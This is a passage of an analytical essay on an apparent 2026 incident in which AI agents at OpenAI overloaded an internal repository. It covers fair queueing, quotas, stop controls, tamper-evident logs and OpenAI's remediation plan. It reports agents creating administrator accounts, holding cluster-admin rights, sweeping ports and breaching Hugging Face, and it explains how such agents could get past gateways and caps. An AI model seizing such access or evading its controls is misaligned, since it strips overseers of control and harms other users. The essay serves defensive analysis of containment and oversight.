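If the server takes requests in order of arrival and refuses those it has no room for, every request has about an 18% chance of an answer. With fair queueing, the server answers all the light users' requests and uses its remaining capacity to answer 55 of the heavy user's. At most one request from each of the other nine users goes ahead of a light user's request. Each takes 10 milliseconds, so the light user waits at most about 90 milliseconds, however many requests the heavy user has queued.

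In general, when total demand exceeds the capacity $C$, each user $i$ with demand $d_i$ receives either that demand or a common ceiling $s$, whichever is smaller. The ceiling is the value that uses up the capacity:

$$\sum_i \min(d_i, s) = C$$

In the example, $s$ is 55. The calculation counts all requests equally, although they are rarely equal. Alan Demers, Srinivasan Keshav and Scott Shenker adapted the method to network packets of different lengths in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989). A package repository could likewise count data or processor time, so that an agent reading a 14 MB listing uses more of its share than one fetching a small package.

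Fair queueing fails if everyone shares an identity. If all ten users logged in under one name, the server would put their requests in a single queue, and each light user would again get 0.9 requests a second. If only the agents shared a login, other users would keep their shares, but one looping agent could starve the others.

Fair queueing also fails if one effort has many identities. Suppose the heavy user is replaced by 1,000 agents, each with its own identity and each sending one request every two seconds. They still send 500 requests a second in total, but the server now has 1,009 queues and can answer only about 0.1 requests a second from each. Each light user therefore gets answers to 2% of its requests, compared with 18% under first come, first served. An operator who gives every run an identity and adds plain fair queueing could leave ordinary users worse off than before.

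The remedy is to divide capacity first among the people or experiments responsible and then among their runs. The 1,000 agents would together get 55 requests a second, and the nine light users would again get 5 each. This works only if each identity records who launched the run, as the delegation tokens described above would do. The operator must still decide what counts as one experiment, because a team that splits an experiment into ten would get ten shares.

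Agents must also be unable to create their own identities. John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can't in practice stop one participant from posing as many. A central authority doesn't help if agents control it, as they did when they created administrator accounts in Artifactory.

### Limits that administrators can't remove

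Administrators can usually raise limits that the service itself enforces, so the operator can instead enforce limits at a gateway, a separate server with different administrators that every request must pass through. But a gateway counts requests, so it can't limit the work a plugin does. To limit that work, the operator has to cap the processor time and memory that the whole service may use on its machine.

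A cluster administrator may be able to remove both that cap and the gateway, and OpenAI's agents had cluster administrator rights on July 19. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that controls should overlap and work independently of one another, and that designers should expect models to attack the controls.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a good reason not to rely on a gateway to contain agents that are trying to escape, but a weaker objection to using quotas to limit load, since an agent that merely polls too often isn't trying to evade controls.

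### Separate instances and stopping jobs

If cybersecurity evaluations produced most of the agents' traffic before July 4, other research could have continued through the outage had those evaluations used a separate repository. The operator would also have known which group of jobs the traffic came from, though not which run. A separate repository would not have reduced the traffic itself.

Separation wastes some capacity. Splitting a server and its traffic in half doubles the average time per request, according to the queueing formula, and an idle half cannot take requests from a busy one. Separate copies on the same cluster also remain vulnerable to the same break-in, such as the takeover of July 19.

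OpenAI's plan includes a version of this measure. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. High-risk workloads are allowed to use only a cached internet service, and only for specific tasks. This closes many routes to the outside, but it may concentrate demand on another shared service, as the original package mirrors did.

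When load becomes excessive, responders need to stop the jobs causing it. On July 19, OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the security alert. It didn't find the last running version of the model family until ten days later, perhaps partly because that version was producing little traffic.

A reliable stop control needs labels that the launcher attaches and agents can't change. It must block new launches as well as end current runs, or an automatic scheduler may replace the runs that responders stopped. It should also revoke each run's credential, because a script that an agent started may keep sending requests after the agent has stopped. If the service requires a credential for every request, revoking it blocks the script's requests even if nobody knows the script exists.

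### Records outside the service

Audit records are useful only if the people or agents under investigation couldn't have changed them. The usual arrangement is for the service to send each record to separate storage, where it can add entries but not edit or delete them. The operator can also link the records, so that each carries a code computed from its own contents and the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

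Here $r_i$ is the new record and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Someone who altered the 500th record would have to recompute every later code, and the last one would no longer match the copy the operator keeps elsewhere.

This protects only what the service had already recorded accurately. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed their scheme in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) around that limit. An intruder who takes over a machine can't secretly change earlier entries but can falsify later ones. At OpenAI, the scheme would have protected records from the message board's first 45 days but left doubt about those from the eight days before the outage, when agents held administrator rights. Records from a gateway could have covered those eight days too, as long as agents didn't control the gateway.

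To trace an overload, each request's record needs the run's identity, the time, the type of request, the amount of data and how long the server worked on it. From these records, an operator could calculate each run's share of the load directly. At 500 bytes a record, a server answering 1,000 requests a second would produce about 43 GB of records a day, which is cheap to store for a few months.

Privacy is the stronger objection to records this detailed. They would let an employer follow each researcher's work closely, and package names alone can reveal an unannounced project. The operator could log a random number for each run and store the list matching numbers to people separately, for use only during an incident. Deleting records early would also protect privacy, but investigators would lose evidence. If OpenAI had kept only 30 days of records, by July 5 it would have lost the first three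 weeks of the message board.

### What OpenAI has announced

OpenAI's plan of August 26 contains four changes that bear directly on load and attribution:

| Change | Status on August 26 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common monitoring | In progress | Identity systems, networks and cluster administration across research environments |
| Volume detection | Applied to approved network connections | Unusual amounts of traffic |
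| Evaluation shutdown | In development | Halting jobs by type of workload, agent or evaluation |
| 30-minute rule | In force for the most severe alerts | Pausing activity that responders can't clear |

Common monitoring could help operators compare events across systems, but it might have missed the accounts that agents created on June 26, because those were inside Artifactory and OpenAI describes the new baseline as covering the platform underneath. Volume detection comes closest to a measure against overload, but it raises an alert without limiting the load. OpenAI lists it alongside tools for catching intruders and stolen data, and doesn't say whether it also applies to traffic between agents and an internal service. OpenAI's plan doesn't mention a quota or a separate identity for each run.

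Software monitors models' written reasoning and actions, and its most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

Half an hour is fast for an investigation, but an overload can grow large in that time. If requests exceed capacity by 100 a second, 180,000 are waiting after half an hour. The rule also might not have changed what happened on June 27, when responders looked into a port sweep and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The sweep was real, so the alert wasn't false in the ordinary sense, but staff might still have cleared it if they thought a hacking evaluation explained the sweep. That depends largely on whether "false positive" means that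 nothing happened or that what happened was acceptable.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It makes no similar claim about the July 4 outage. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour involved, so success on that incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. The monitors look for signs such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, but an agent can poll a repository too often without doing any of these.

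More monitoring also means more false alarms. Suppose a company launches 50,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of the harmful runs and 0.1% of the others. The monitor will produce about 10 correct alerts and 50 false ones. If each false alert takes 20 minutes to clear, staff will spend nearly 17 hours a day on them, and any they can't clear in time will interrupt legitimate research. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate.

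In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said that it was adopting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". By August 26, according to OpenAI, it had paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It called the costs and delays to its research significant but gave no figures.

Part of the plan was already in force in August. OpenAI required its reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The rule does not cover less capable models, which can overload a repository just as easily. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since finished the common monitoring or the shutdown tool.

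In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, which could give outsiders more information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these projects, in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

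### The case for independent investigation

In a July 28 post, METR set out how outside researchers could investigate AI agents that act against human intentions. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies, so its case does not depend on Hugging Face alone.

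METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had only some of this access at OpenAI. They interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth, but their remit did not include the main model's training.

METR's questions are mostly about why agents misbehave and how training led them to do it. The answers would help distinguish a side effect from an attack, but they wouldn't explain why a server failed. To explain that, investigators would need the request logs, a history of changes to settings, the server's capacity and ideally a copy of the server on which to replay the traffic. A system built around misbehaviour might not investigate an overload caused by well-behaved agents. Aviation regulators avoid a similar gap by also collecting reports of near misses,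 and the port sweep of June 27 would have suited such a report.

Companies could publish more without waiting for outside investigators. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, finds that recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute varied widely in detail, and raises the question of what a standard disclosure form should contain. For an outage, the form could start with how traffic compared with a normal day, which resource ran out, when the outage started and ended, and which jobs stopped. Of these details, OpenAI has published only the approximate start of the July 4 outage and the time the rebuilt service came online.
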